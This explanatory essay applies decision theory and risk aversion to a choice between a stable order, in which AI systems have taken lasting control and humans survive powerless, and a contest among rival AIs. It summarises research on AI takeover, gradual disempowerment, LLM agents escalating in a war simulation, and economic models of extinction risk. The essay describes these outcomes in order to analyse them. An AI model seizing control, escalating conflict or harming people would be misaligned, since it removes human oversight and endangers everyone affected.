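# Risk aversion and society's choice between a bleak certainty and a gamble over AI outcomes

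## The choice between a bleak certainty and a gamble

Risk aversion is a preference for a safer prospect over a more uncertain one that is just as good on average. Economists use the idea to explain why people buy insurance and why investors want a higher return on shares than on government bonds. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers apply it to what a whole society should prefer when AI could lead to very different futures.

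One form of that question sets a bleak certainty against a gamble. The certainty is a stable order, in which one AI system or a coalition of them would take lasting control of the world. People would survive, but without power or any realistic way to regain it. The gamble is a contest among rival AI systems, with none in control. People might end up running their own affairs again, but they might also all die or live on in lasting misery.

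A cautious society would often choose the stable order over the gamble, but not always. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, offers several accounts of what caution is, and societies that follow different accounts can make different choices.

Governments make decisions that shift the odds between these two options, even though the options will never appear on a ballot. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines the extreme case of control, a singleton, as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. According to the same account, a monopoly over AI development makes a singleton more likely, and decentralised development makes one less likely. A state that concentrates advanced AI research in one national project, or breaks such a project up, therefore shifts the odds between the two futures, whether or not its officials think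 of it that way.

### Life under the stable order

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could survive yet lose all influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and give them some say, and that reason would be much weaker if the state were funded by taxes on AI profits. Human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders that automated forces might carry out, and with enough surveillance those forces could stop a protest before it had any effect. In the most extreme outcome, people would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

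In this story, ordinary competition among firms and states is enough to leave humans powerless, even if no AI seizes power. The story therefore supports the idea that humans would be permanently powerless in the stable order better than it supports the idea that a single ruler would control it.

It is unclear how bleak such a life would be. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich in absolute terms but no longer control anything, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales similarly distinguishes disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over the course of civilisation, from incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a decent day-to-day life. Humanity could suffer disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales mostly leaves aside how bad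 either would be, which a society facing this choice would have to decide.

### How a contest could end

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, catalogue the ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. They define conflict as any outcome in which one party could have done better without making the others worse off, among parties whose aims partly overlap and partly clash. Examples include wars and overfished lakes. Conflict can still occur when each AI is faithful to its owner, because the owners' interests clash. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation in which AI agents ran eight nations. All five language models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. The result is a reason to take escalation seriously, but it comes from old models playing a game and can't support an estimate of the probability of extinction.

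A contest between AIs could kill everybody by making it harder for any of them to spare humans. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a secure AI ruler could keep humans alive by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month, and giving up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually command. Even a faint wish to preserve humanity might then be enough. But if rival AIs were in an industrial race and could not coordinate, any one that showed the same restraint could lose a substantial share of its resources, and a faint wish would no longer be enough. Rivalry might also lead to an earlier attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two hostile AIs confronts humans early to get an advantage over the other.

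Some possible outcomes are worse than extinction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses bargaining failure, in which each party ends up much worse off than under a negotiated agreement, and includes human extinction or something worse among the possible results. Redwood Research mentions one mechanism, an AI that harms people to carry out a threat, though it considers active motives to harm humans unlikely.

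The good ending has less support. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of a world with many AI agents. Bales does describe how a good ending could come about. If no AI has a decisive advantage, people might ally with some AI systems against others, and an AI that expects such resistance may prefer trade to force. This makes recovery possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

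Pairing one ruler with predictability and many rivals with volatility is a simplification. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a relatively stable balance among many AIs that compete and cooperate. *The polarity problem draft* reverses the pairing. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single all-powerful AI is a gamble, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AIs will share those values. With a hundred independent systems, the share would usually fall between 4 and 16 percent. A hundred copies of one model would be as much of a gamble as a single AI, because they would all have the same values. The stable order describes the situation after the gamble on a single ruler has been taken, when the ruler is already known to be bad.

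### The running example

We can compare the two futures by giving each possible ending a welfare score, which measures how good it is before anyone's attitude to risk is considered. Extinction scores 0, and flourishing, with people in charge again, scores 100. These two scores are set by convention, like the values for the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, but every other score is a substantive judgement. A score of 10 for the stable order means that it lies a tenth of the way from extinction to flourishing, and a score of −50 for lasting misery means that it is much worse than extinction.

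| Option | Ending | Welfare score | Probability | Score × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable order | Bleak survival | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Contest | Flourishing | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Contest | Extinction | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Contest | Lasting misery | −50 | 0.1 | −5 |

None of these numbers is an estimate. They are easy to work with by hand, and they make the choice hard.

The expected value of an option is its average welfare score: multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. For the contest this gives

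0.2 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = 15.

The stable order has an expected value of 10. A risk-neutral society, which considers only expected value, therefore picks the contest, even though the contest turns out worse than the stable order eight times in ten.

The sure 10 is the least realistic entry in the table. Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could itself end in extinction. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, would carry about a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years. It also expects such a takeover to kill around half of the people now alive. A stable order with a one-in-four chance of extinction, and a score of 10 otherwise, is itself a gamble, with an expected value of only 7.5. The example keeps the 10 certain because the effect of caution is easier to see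 when only one option is uncertain.

### Spread and the price of avoiding it

Caution concerns how far apart the possible results are, so spread must be defined separately from the average. A mean-preserving spread shifts probability from the middle of a prospect towards both extremes without changing the expected value. For example, replacing a sure 10 with an even chance of 0 or 20 keeps the average at 10 but moves the possible results further apart. A risk-averse society prefers the sure 10, while a risk-neutral one is indifferent.

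The contest averages 15, which is 5 points more than the stable order's sure 10. It is therefore a mean-preserving spread of a sure 15, not of the stable order. Risk aversion alone implies that a sure 15 is better than the contest, but it doesn't settle whether a sure 10 is. People who argue that we should take the stable order because we should be careful assume, without showing it, that a sure 10 is also better.

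The certainty equivalent of a gamble measures how strong a decision-maker's risk aversion is. It is the sure outcome that the decision-maker considers exactly as good as the gamble. If a society considers a sure 7 as good as an even chance of 0 or 20, its certainty equivalent for that gamble is 7, and it is willing to give up 3 points from the average of 10 to avoid the risk. In the running example the threshold is 10, so a risk-averse society whose certainty equivalent for the contest is 12 still gambles, while one whose certainty equivalent is 8 chooses the stable order.

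The certainty equivalent can be lower than the average for three reasons. First, further gains may matter less the better things already are, so that going from 10 to 100 counts for less than nine times as much as going from 0 to 10. Expected utility theory represents this with a curved utility function. Second, worse outcomes may deserve extra weight simply because they are worse than the others, as in risk-weighted expected utility. Third, the probabilities may be unknown, and a society may then want to guard against the less favourable possibilities, which theorists call ambiguity aversion.

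Nobody knows the probabilities of AI outcomes precisely enough to justify the table's 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The *2026 international safety report*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report by the security association ASIS International, describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely AI systems are to escape everyone's control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about.

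### Why "choose the lower variance" is not yet a rule

A simpler approach would be for a cautious society to choose the option with the lower variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. The stable order's variance is 0, and the contest's is 2,025, or a standard deviation of 45 points.

This rule fails because variance measures how far apart the results lie and ignores how good they are. Guaranteed flourishing, guaranteed extinction and guaranteed misery all have a variance of 0. An improvement can even count against an option. If the best ending of the contest rises from 100 to 200 and the others stay the same, the variance more than triples.

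Any sensible rule has to start by ranking the outcomes, and extinction and the bleak order are the hardest to place. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and stress that these endpoints are not equivalent. Disempowerment, as they define it, could be permanent even while people survive and prosper materially. A life of comfortable powerlessness might deserve a score of 30. A risk-neutral society would then choose the stable order over the gamble's expected 15, and risk aversion would not change the choice. Life on the industrial farm, however, might be worse than no life at all and deserve −10.

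The stable order has zero variance at each of these scores, but its score still affects the choice. If it scores 10, extinction and misery both rank below it, and the contest has a 0.8 probability of leaving humanity worse off. If it scores −10, only misery ranks below it, and that probability falls to 0.1. A society that mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes then has a strong reason to gamble, although one that considered only the worst case would still refuse because misery scores −50.

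## Caution as diminishing returns

The most familiar reason for caution is diminishing returns. An extra point of welfare may matter less in a flourishing world than in a bleak one, just as an extra £1,000 matters less to a millionaire than to a student. Economists express this with a utility function u, which turns a welfare score x into a utility u(x). They then rank options by expected utility, which is the same weighted average as expected value but uses utilities instead of welfare scores.

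Concave utility rises by less with each further point. One example is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50),

where exp(y) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. With this function the first 10 points above extinction add 0.181 to utility, and the next 10 add only 0.148. A society that swaps a sure 10 for an even chance of 0 or 20 therefore stakes 0.181 to win 0.148 at even odds. Its expected utility falls from 0.181 to 0.165, and its certainty equivalent for the gamble is about 9. Every concave function gives the same kind of result, because a mean-preserving spread moves probability down to where points matter more and up to where they matter less.

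A deeper reason for ranking options this way comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. As the philosopher Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, they showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Such a person can compare any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them (independence). However bad an outcome is, the person would risk it at some odds (continuity). Preferences that meet these conditions determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

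The theorem rules out caution about utility itself. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between a sure utility of 0.5 and any gamble with an expected utility of 0.5, so any caution must come from the shape of u.

### Measuring the curve

Economists usually measure curvature by absolute risk aversion, also known as the Arrow–Pratt measure:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

Here u′ is the slope of the function, which is the value of one more point, and u″ is how fast the slope changes. Dividing one by the other cancels the arbitrary unit of utility. For a small gamble, the number of points worth giving up to avoid the risk is roughly half the variance times A. The function above has A = 0.02 at every score, and an even chance of 0 or 20 has a variance of 100, so avoiding that gamble should be worth about 1 point. That matches the certainty equivalent of 9, which is 1 point below the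 gamble's mean.

Relative risk aversion, R(x) = x × A(x), is the matching measure for gambles over a proportion of what someone has, such as a tenth of their income. The two standard families of utility functions each hold one of these measures constant:

- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), where a is greater than 0 and A(x) = a.
- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln x when γ = 1, where γ is greater than 0 and R(x) = γ.

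A society with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is equally willing to take a given gamble over 10 points whether it starts at 0 or at 90. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), being rich or poor doesn't change a person's willingness to stake a tenth of their income at given odds.

CRRA works for goods with a natural zero, such as income, but it is undefined for a welfare score of −50. Adding a constant to every score fixes this, but the choice then depends on the constant. With logarithmic utility, adding 100 to every score gives the contest a certainty equivalent of about 7, so the stable order is the better choice. Adding 200 instead raises the certainty equivalent to nearly 11, which makes the contest better. With CARA, adding a constant doesn't change the choice, so CARA suits the running example better.

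### The running example with a curve

The function from the start of this section is a CARA function with a = 1/50. Applied to the two futures, it gives:

| Option | Ending | Welfare score | Utility | Probability | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable order | Bleak survival | 10 | 0.181 | 1 | 0.181 |
| Contest | Flourishing | 100 | 0.865 | 0.2 | 0.173 |
| Contest | Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
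| Contest | Lasting misery | −50 | −1.718 | 0.1 | −0.172 |

The contest has an expected utility of about 0.001, so this society prefers the stable order by a wide margin. The contest's certainty equivalent is about 0.06, so the society would consider it barely better than certain extinction. Flourishing is twice as likely as lasting misery and twice as far from extinction on the welfare scale. But its utility is only half as far from zero as misery's, so the two outcomes' contributions to expected utility cancel almost exactly.

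The choice depends heavily on how fast returns diminish, which the number 50 sets here. A society with this curve would accept a sure 28 in place of an even chance of extinction or flourishing. Replacing 50 with 100 makes the curve gentler and raises the contest's certainty equivalent to about 6. With 200 it is just over 10, and the society gambles. It starts to prefer the gamble at about 186. Lowering the number from 50 to just 49 makes the contest worse than certain extinction.

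### Ceilings and bottomless drops

The families also differ at the extremes, and a gamble that includes extinction is sensitive to this.

| Utility function | As x rises | As x falls |
|---|---|---|
| CARA | Approaches a ceiling of 1 | Is 0 at zero, then drops without limit below it |
| CRRA, γ below 1 | Rises without limit | Stays finite at zero |
| CRRA, γ = 1 (logarithm) | Rises without limit | Drops without limit near zero |
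| CRRA, γ above 1 | Approaches a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1) | Drops without limit near zero |

A ceiling on utility limits how much a wonderful outcome can make up for a terrible one. If flourishing scored a million instead of 100, its utility would rise from 0.865 to almost exactly 1, and the expected utility of the contest would rise to about 0.03, still far below the stable order's 0.18. With these probabilities and this curve, no improvement in flourishing could make the contest worth choosing. Economists' models of AI growth are also sensitive to whether utility has a ceiling.

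This looks less like prudence when we compare small and large gambles. A society with the curve in the running example would turn down an even chance of losing 10 points or gaining 12, which sounds sensible. But it would also turn down an even chance of losing 35 points or gaining any number of points, however large. As Stefánsson reports, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind for money. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning an infinite amount. This is because a slight drop in the value of each extra dollar compounds over thousands of dollars. So we can't find the right curve for choices about humanity's future by extrapolating from how people treat modest bets.

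If extinction means zero consumption and γ is at least 1, extinction has a utility of minus infinity. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then make an option worse than any safe alternative, however bleak. Expected utility also couldn't rank two options that both carry some risk of extinction, even if the risks were 1 percent and 99 percent.

Such a utility function breaks the continuity condition, and hardly anyone behaves as if they had one. Stefánsson points out that many people say they would never risk their lives for £10, yet they would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving extinction a finite utility, but the curve doesn't determine that number, so the modeller has to judge separately how bad extinction is.

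### What is the curve a curve of?

In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, the economist Friedman argues that risk aversion, as economists define it, describes a person's taste for money, not for risk. Most people would prefer a job that pays $60,000 to one with equal odds of paying $20,000 or $100,000, because they buy the most important things first and so extra dollars matter less. The same person can still be risk seeking in years of life. Friedman imagines a patient who will die in 15 years without an operation. The operation gives an even chance of living 30 years or dying at once. The patient wants above all to raise children, which takes more than 15 years, and so chooses the operation.

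A society choosing between the two AI futures also has to decide which good it is considering. The next table describes the same endings in terms of four goods and pairs each with one plausible utility function. The probabilities come from the running example, and all the numbers are invented.

| Good | Stable order | Flourishing | Extinction | Lasting misery | Utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
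| Consumption per person (today = 1) | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Logarithmic | Stable order, however small the risk of extinction |
| Further years of life per person | 40 | 400 | 0 | 40 | Linear | Contest, by 84 expected years to 40 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 100 | 0 | −50 | CARA, a = 1/50 | Stable order, unless the curve is much gentler |
| Share of cosmic resources used well | One billionth | 1 | 0 | Minus one billionth | Linear | Contest, even if flourishing had a chance of one in 100 million |

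The disagreement comes partly from the choice of goods and partly from the shape of their utility curves. If years of life had diminishing value, with utility equal to their square root, the stable order would score higher in that row, 6.3 to 4.6. Years of life are also a poor measure of this choice, because a year of misery counts as much as a year of bleak survival.

Total welfare avoids that fault, but it is odd for it to have diminishing returns. In the running example, a gain of 10 points adds six times as much utility when the world starts at 0 as when it starts at 90. If those 10 points come from curing a painful disease, the cure does the patients just as much good in either world, so it is hard to see why it should count for less because other people are flourishing.

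The last row depends on whether value keeps growing as people use more of the universe. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the research organisation Forethought's "Better Futures" series, contrasts preferences that are easy to satisfy with preferences that are linear in resources. Someone who wants a comfortable life gains little from a second galaxy, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value it as much as the first. In the essay's example, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want.

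The same contrast matters for the stable order, in which an AI ruler might leave people a tiny fraction of the universe. On a linear view, humanity would have lost almost everything, and even a slim chance of flourishing would be worth a great deal. On a view that is easy to satisfy, a decent life on one planet could be close to the best possible future, so the order's value depends on whether the ruler would allow such a life.

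Forethought expects returns to diminish more slowly for altruistic preferences than for self-interested ones, so people's choices might become more linear as they grow richer. It is cautious about this, because people could also want galaxies for themselves, like collector's items. Billionaires give away roughly 6 percent of an estimated annual return on their wealth, which is weak evidence that great wealth does not make people altruistic. A richer society might therefore gamble more, but for ends that have little to do with the common good.

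A linear view doesn't always favour the contest either. The table assumes that misery stays on one planet. Suppose instead that it spread across the universe, and that resources used to create misery did twice as much harm as the same resources could do good. The contest would then be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0, and the stable order would be better by a billionth. Forethought warns that if rival groups carry out threats against each other, even a small share of resources spent that way could destroy most of the future's value on views that give bad things more weight than good ones. Like the CARA function, some of these views limit how good the future can be but not how bad.

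### Does a measure of goodness need a second curve?

The calculation in the running example faces a serious objection. The welfare score already measures how good each ending is, so if comfort, freedom and long life bring diminishing returns, whoever set the scores should have allowed for that. Curving the scores again needs some further reason.

The way decision theorists construct a utility scale strengthens the objection. Stefánsson describes the standard method, which considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes and finds the chance of the best at which a person ranks the gamble equal to a middling outcome for certain. If that chance is 75 percent, the middling outcome lies three quarters of the way up the scale. The society in the running example would give up the stable order for a 21 percent chance of flourishing, with extinction otherwise, so the stable order should score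 21 rather than 10. Extending the scale downwards gives lasting misery a score of about −199.

These new scores remove the curve. A risk-neutral society would value the contest at 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 199, or about 0.1, and the stable order at 21, so it would make the same choice as before. One person could say that the stable order is a tenth as good as flourishing and that society should be cautious. Another could say that it is a fifth as good, that misery is four times as bad as the first person thought, and that no caution is needed. Under expected utility theory, nobody could tell from their choices which view each person held.

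They really disagree only if goodness has a scale of its own, independent of gambles. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1950s, when the economist John Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to defend utilitarianism. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the overall good is a sum of individuals' utilities. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that these utilities need not measure well-being. An outcome that is better for someone has a higher utility, but a gap twice as large in utility need not be twice as large in well-being. If Sen and Weymark are right, a society can score the stable order at 10 and separately decide to be cautious, and its utility function can be a curved version of the score.

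Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later accepted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still judged their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise scale before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. Everyone agrees which is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using gambles, and he had not confused utility with some other quantity people already understood.

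Greaves considers three ways of building a scale without gambles. The first is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states. The second is to find a physical measure of happiness in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire. The third is to add up separate contributions from parts of life such as health and education, which works only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. The first two assume that happiness is all that matters to well-being, and Greaves doubts that the parts of life are independent enough for the third. Nobody has used any of these methods to compare a bleak AI order with extinction, so a score of 10 based on intuition alone may be no more precise than "twice as big".

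Another reply is that caution is an attitude in its own right. Stefánsson imagines two people who both value money linearly, so going from £50 to £100 matters exactly as much to them as going from £0 to £50. One eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses because they detest gambling. If this is possible, a curved utility function misdescribes the cautious person, who values each extra pound equally. Aumann (2016) also separates risk aversion from diminishing marginal utility. He keeps the usual measure of curvature but argues that it must use the right scale, which is generally not money.

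Economists have traditionally answered that a utility function only has to represent choices, so it doesn't matter whether its curvature comes from how people value the good or from their dislike of risk. That may be enough for predicting how people buy insurance. But as Stefánsson notes, critics object that policy advice needs utilities that exist before the choice and can justify it. A society that chooses between the two AI futures only once has no record of similar choices for a utility function to represent.

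Diminishing returns are a good reason to be cautious about money or consumption, but a weak reason to be cautious about goodness itself. A society that trusts its welfare scores and still wants to avoid the contest has to justify its caution some other way, for instance by giving extra weight to the worse endings.

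## What models of AI development find when utility is curved

Economists who model AI development usually apply curved utility to consumption, where diminishing returns are easiest to defend. They ask how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for the possible benefits of advanced AI. This question is related to the choice between the stable order and the contest, although their models include neither. The published answers range from almost no risk to any risk short of certain extinction. They depend on the society's risk aversion and on assumptions largely unrelated to it.

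### Forty years of fast growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024) models a social planner who chooses for everyone, maximising expected utility. The planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant for ever. He calls his risk figures "completely made up".

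The planner has to compare lives with consumption. In American estimates, saving a 40-year-old is worth around $10 million. Such a person might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones calls this ratio v and sets it at 6.

Suppose utility is logarithmic, today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of 0. A year of life today then has a utility of 6. After T years of growth at rate g, it has a utility of v + gT. If d is the yearly risk, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−dT), so the planner maximises

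exp(−dT) × (v + gT).

One more year of AI adds g to the survivors' utility and puts a fraction d of all their utility at risk. The planner stops when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when d(v + gT) = g. Rearranging gives

T = 1/d − v/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

In the first year the planner gains 0.10 and loses 0.06. By year 40 the utility of being alive has risen to 10, so the loss from another year would be 0.10, equal to the gain. Consumption is then 55 times today's level, and the chance that everyone has died is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three.

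The planner takes this enormous risk to raise expected utility only from 6 to 6.7. The choice also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. At 2 percent, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, which means that the planner never switches the AI on. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to say whether it is above or below that level.

### A ceiling on riches

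Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can compensate for almost any danger. When relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Life today still has a utility of 6, but even infinite consumption would only raise it to 7. The planner then has much less to gain, as Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent show:

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Years of running AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
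|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner refuses AI in all three cases.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

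| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Moving from today's consumption to infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven risk if consumption otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain. With Jones's discounting, that growth is worth half as much as the singularity, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1 percent.

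At γ = 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

Longer lives change the results far more than infinite wealth does. At γ = 2, the singularity raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, while halving the death rate raises it from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because the curve applies to consumption within each year, so a second century of life counts as much as the first, apart from discounting. In a simple example from Jones, the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans doubles the total years lived, so the planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it.

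Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate sharply, the acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because the planner has a more valuable future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure depends on the assumption that births continue at the same rate, so that a longer-lived population grows faster forever.

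### Handing over control

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a planner deciding whether to develop transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth can explode only if AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their planner therefore gambles on giving up control, which brings the model closer to the choice between the stable order and the contest.

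They build up the probability of doom from four others: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good initial goals can't be corrected when circumstances change (p₄). The total is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50 percent, the chance of doom is about 19 percent. An AI with the wrong goals might ignore people entirely, or supply most of what they need but leave out something essential, such as fresh water. An AI that nobody can correct might let the side effects of growth build up, or stop working once people depend on it.

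In the main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and γ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept. They also calculate how soon a certain extinction would have to come for the planner to prefer going without AI.

| γ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
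|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 (logarithm) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

A planner who rejects a 1 percent chance of extinction would accept certain extinction in 196 years because of discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28 percent of the value of a future in which utility is already close to its ceiling.

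The planner is similarly cautious about other kinds of danger. If an AI that starts out well might kill everyone after 50 years, the planner accepts at most a 1.2 percent chance of that. If the yearly danger rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the main case never develops the AI.

### The price of removing the risk

A society could also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million value of a life, which makes removing a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this value could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare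 of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at much larger figures. They calculate what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, for ever, to make a good outcome certain. With log utility and the growth and discount rates of their main case, the planner would give up:

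- 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction;
- 92 percent to prevent certain extinction in 100 years;
- 25 percent to remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years.

With higher risk aversion, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe.

These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year. Someone who gives up 87.5 percent of consumption starts with an eighth of what they could have had, but regains the original level in about seven years. The figures measure the value of removing the danger completely, so a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on research that might reduce it only slightly. Jones therefore makes his estimate depend on how effective the spending is.

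### A bet on a longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts far higher risks than the economists do in their cautious cases. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), those people will all eventually die, so he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

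His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent.

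This treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds a curve with constant relative risk aversion, but applies it to a person's total life-years, adjusted for quality and discounted over time. He sets γ at 0.26, based on estimates from health economics. Someone with that curve would risk immediate death to double their remaining life only if the chance of success were at least about 60 percent.

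We can see what such a curve does to the 97 percent by leaving out discounting and treating both lifespans as certain. The highest acceptable risk becomes

1 − 35^(γ−1).

| γ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

The acceptable risk falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so Bostrom's utility curve is quite gentle. His discount rate matters more than the curve. Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent even if utility is linear, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away.

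Bostrom's more detailed models calculate when to launch, because safety research could reduce the danger over time. But about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives an optimal wait of about 9.4 years, without discounting or curved utility. By then the risk has fallen to 19 percent, and another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost during the delay.

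If life after superintelligence is twice as good and people discount the future at 3 percent, Bostrom's equations give a wait of 6.7 years and a 25 percent risk at launch. Adding the curve with γ = 0.26 lengthens the wait to about 8.4 years and lowers the risk to about 21 percent. This matches his general finding that risk aversion lengthens delays and makes launches somewhat safer without changing the results dramatically.

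Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once a complete system exists for researchers to test. In many of his models, the best strategy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes.

In Bostrom's models, giving priority to the worst-off shortens the timeline further. On a prioritarian view, a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many can't wait for a safer one. Diminishing returns to each person's life-years also give extra weight to people who have little, but in these models they make society wait longer.

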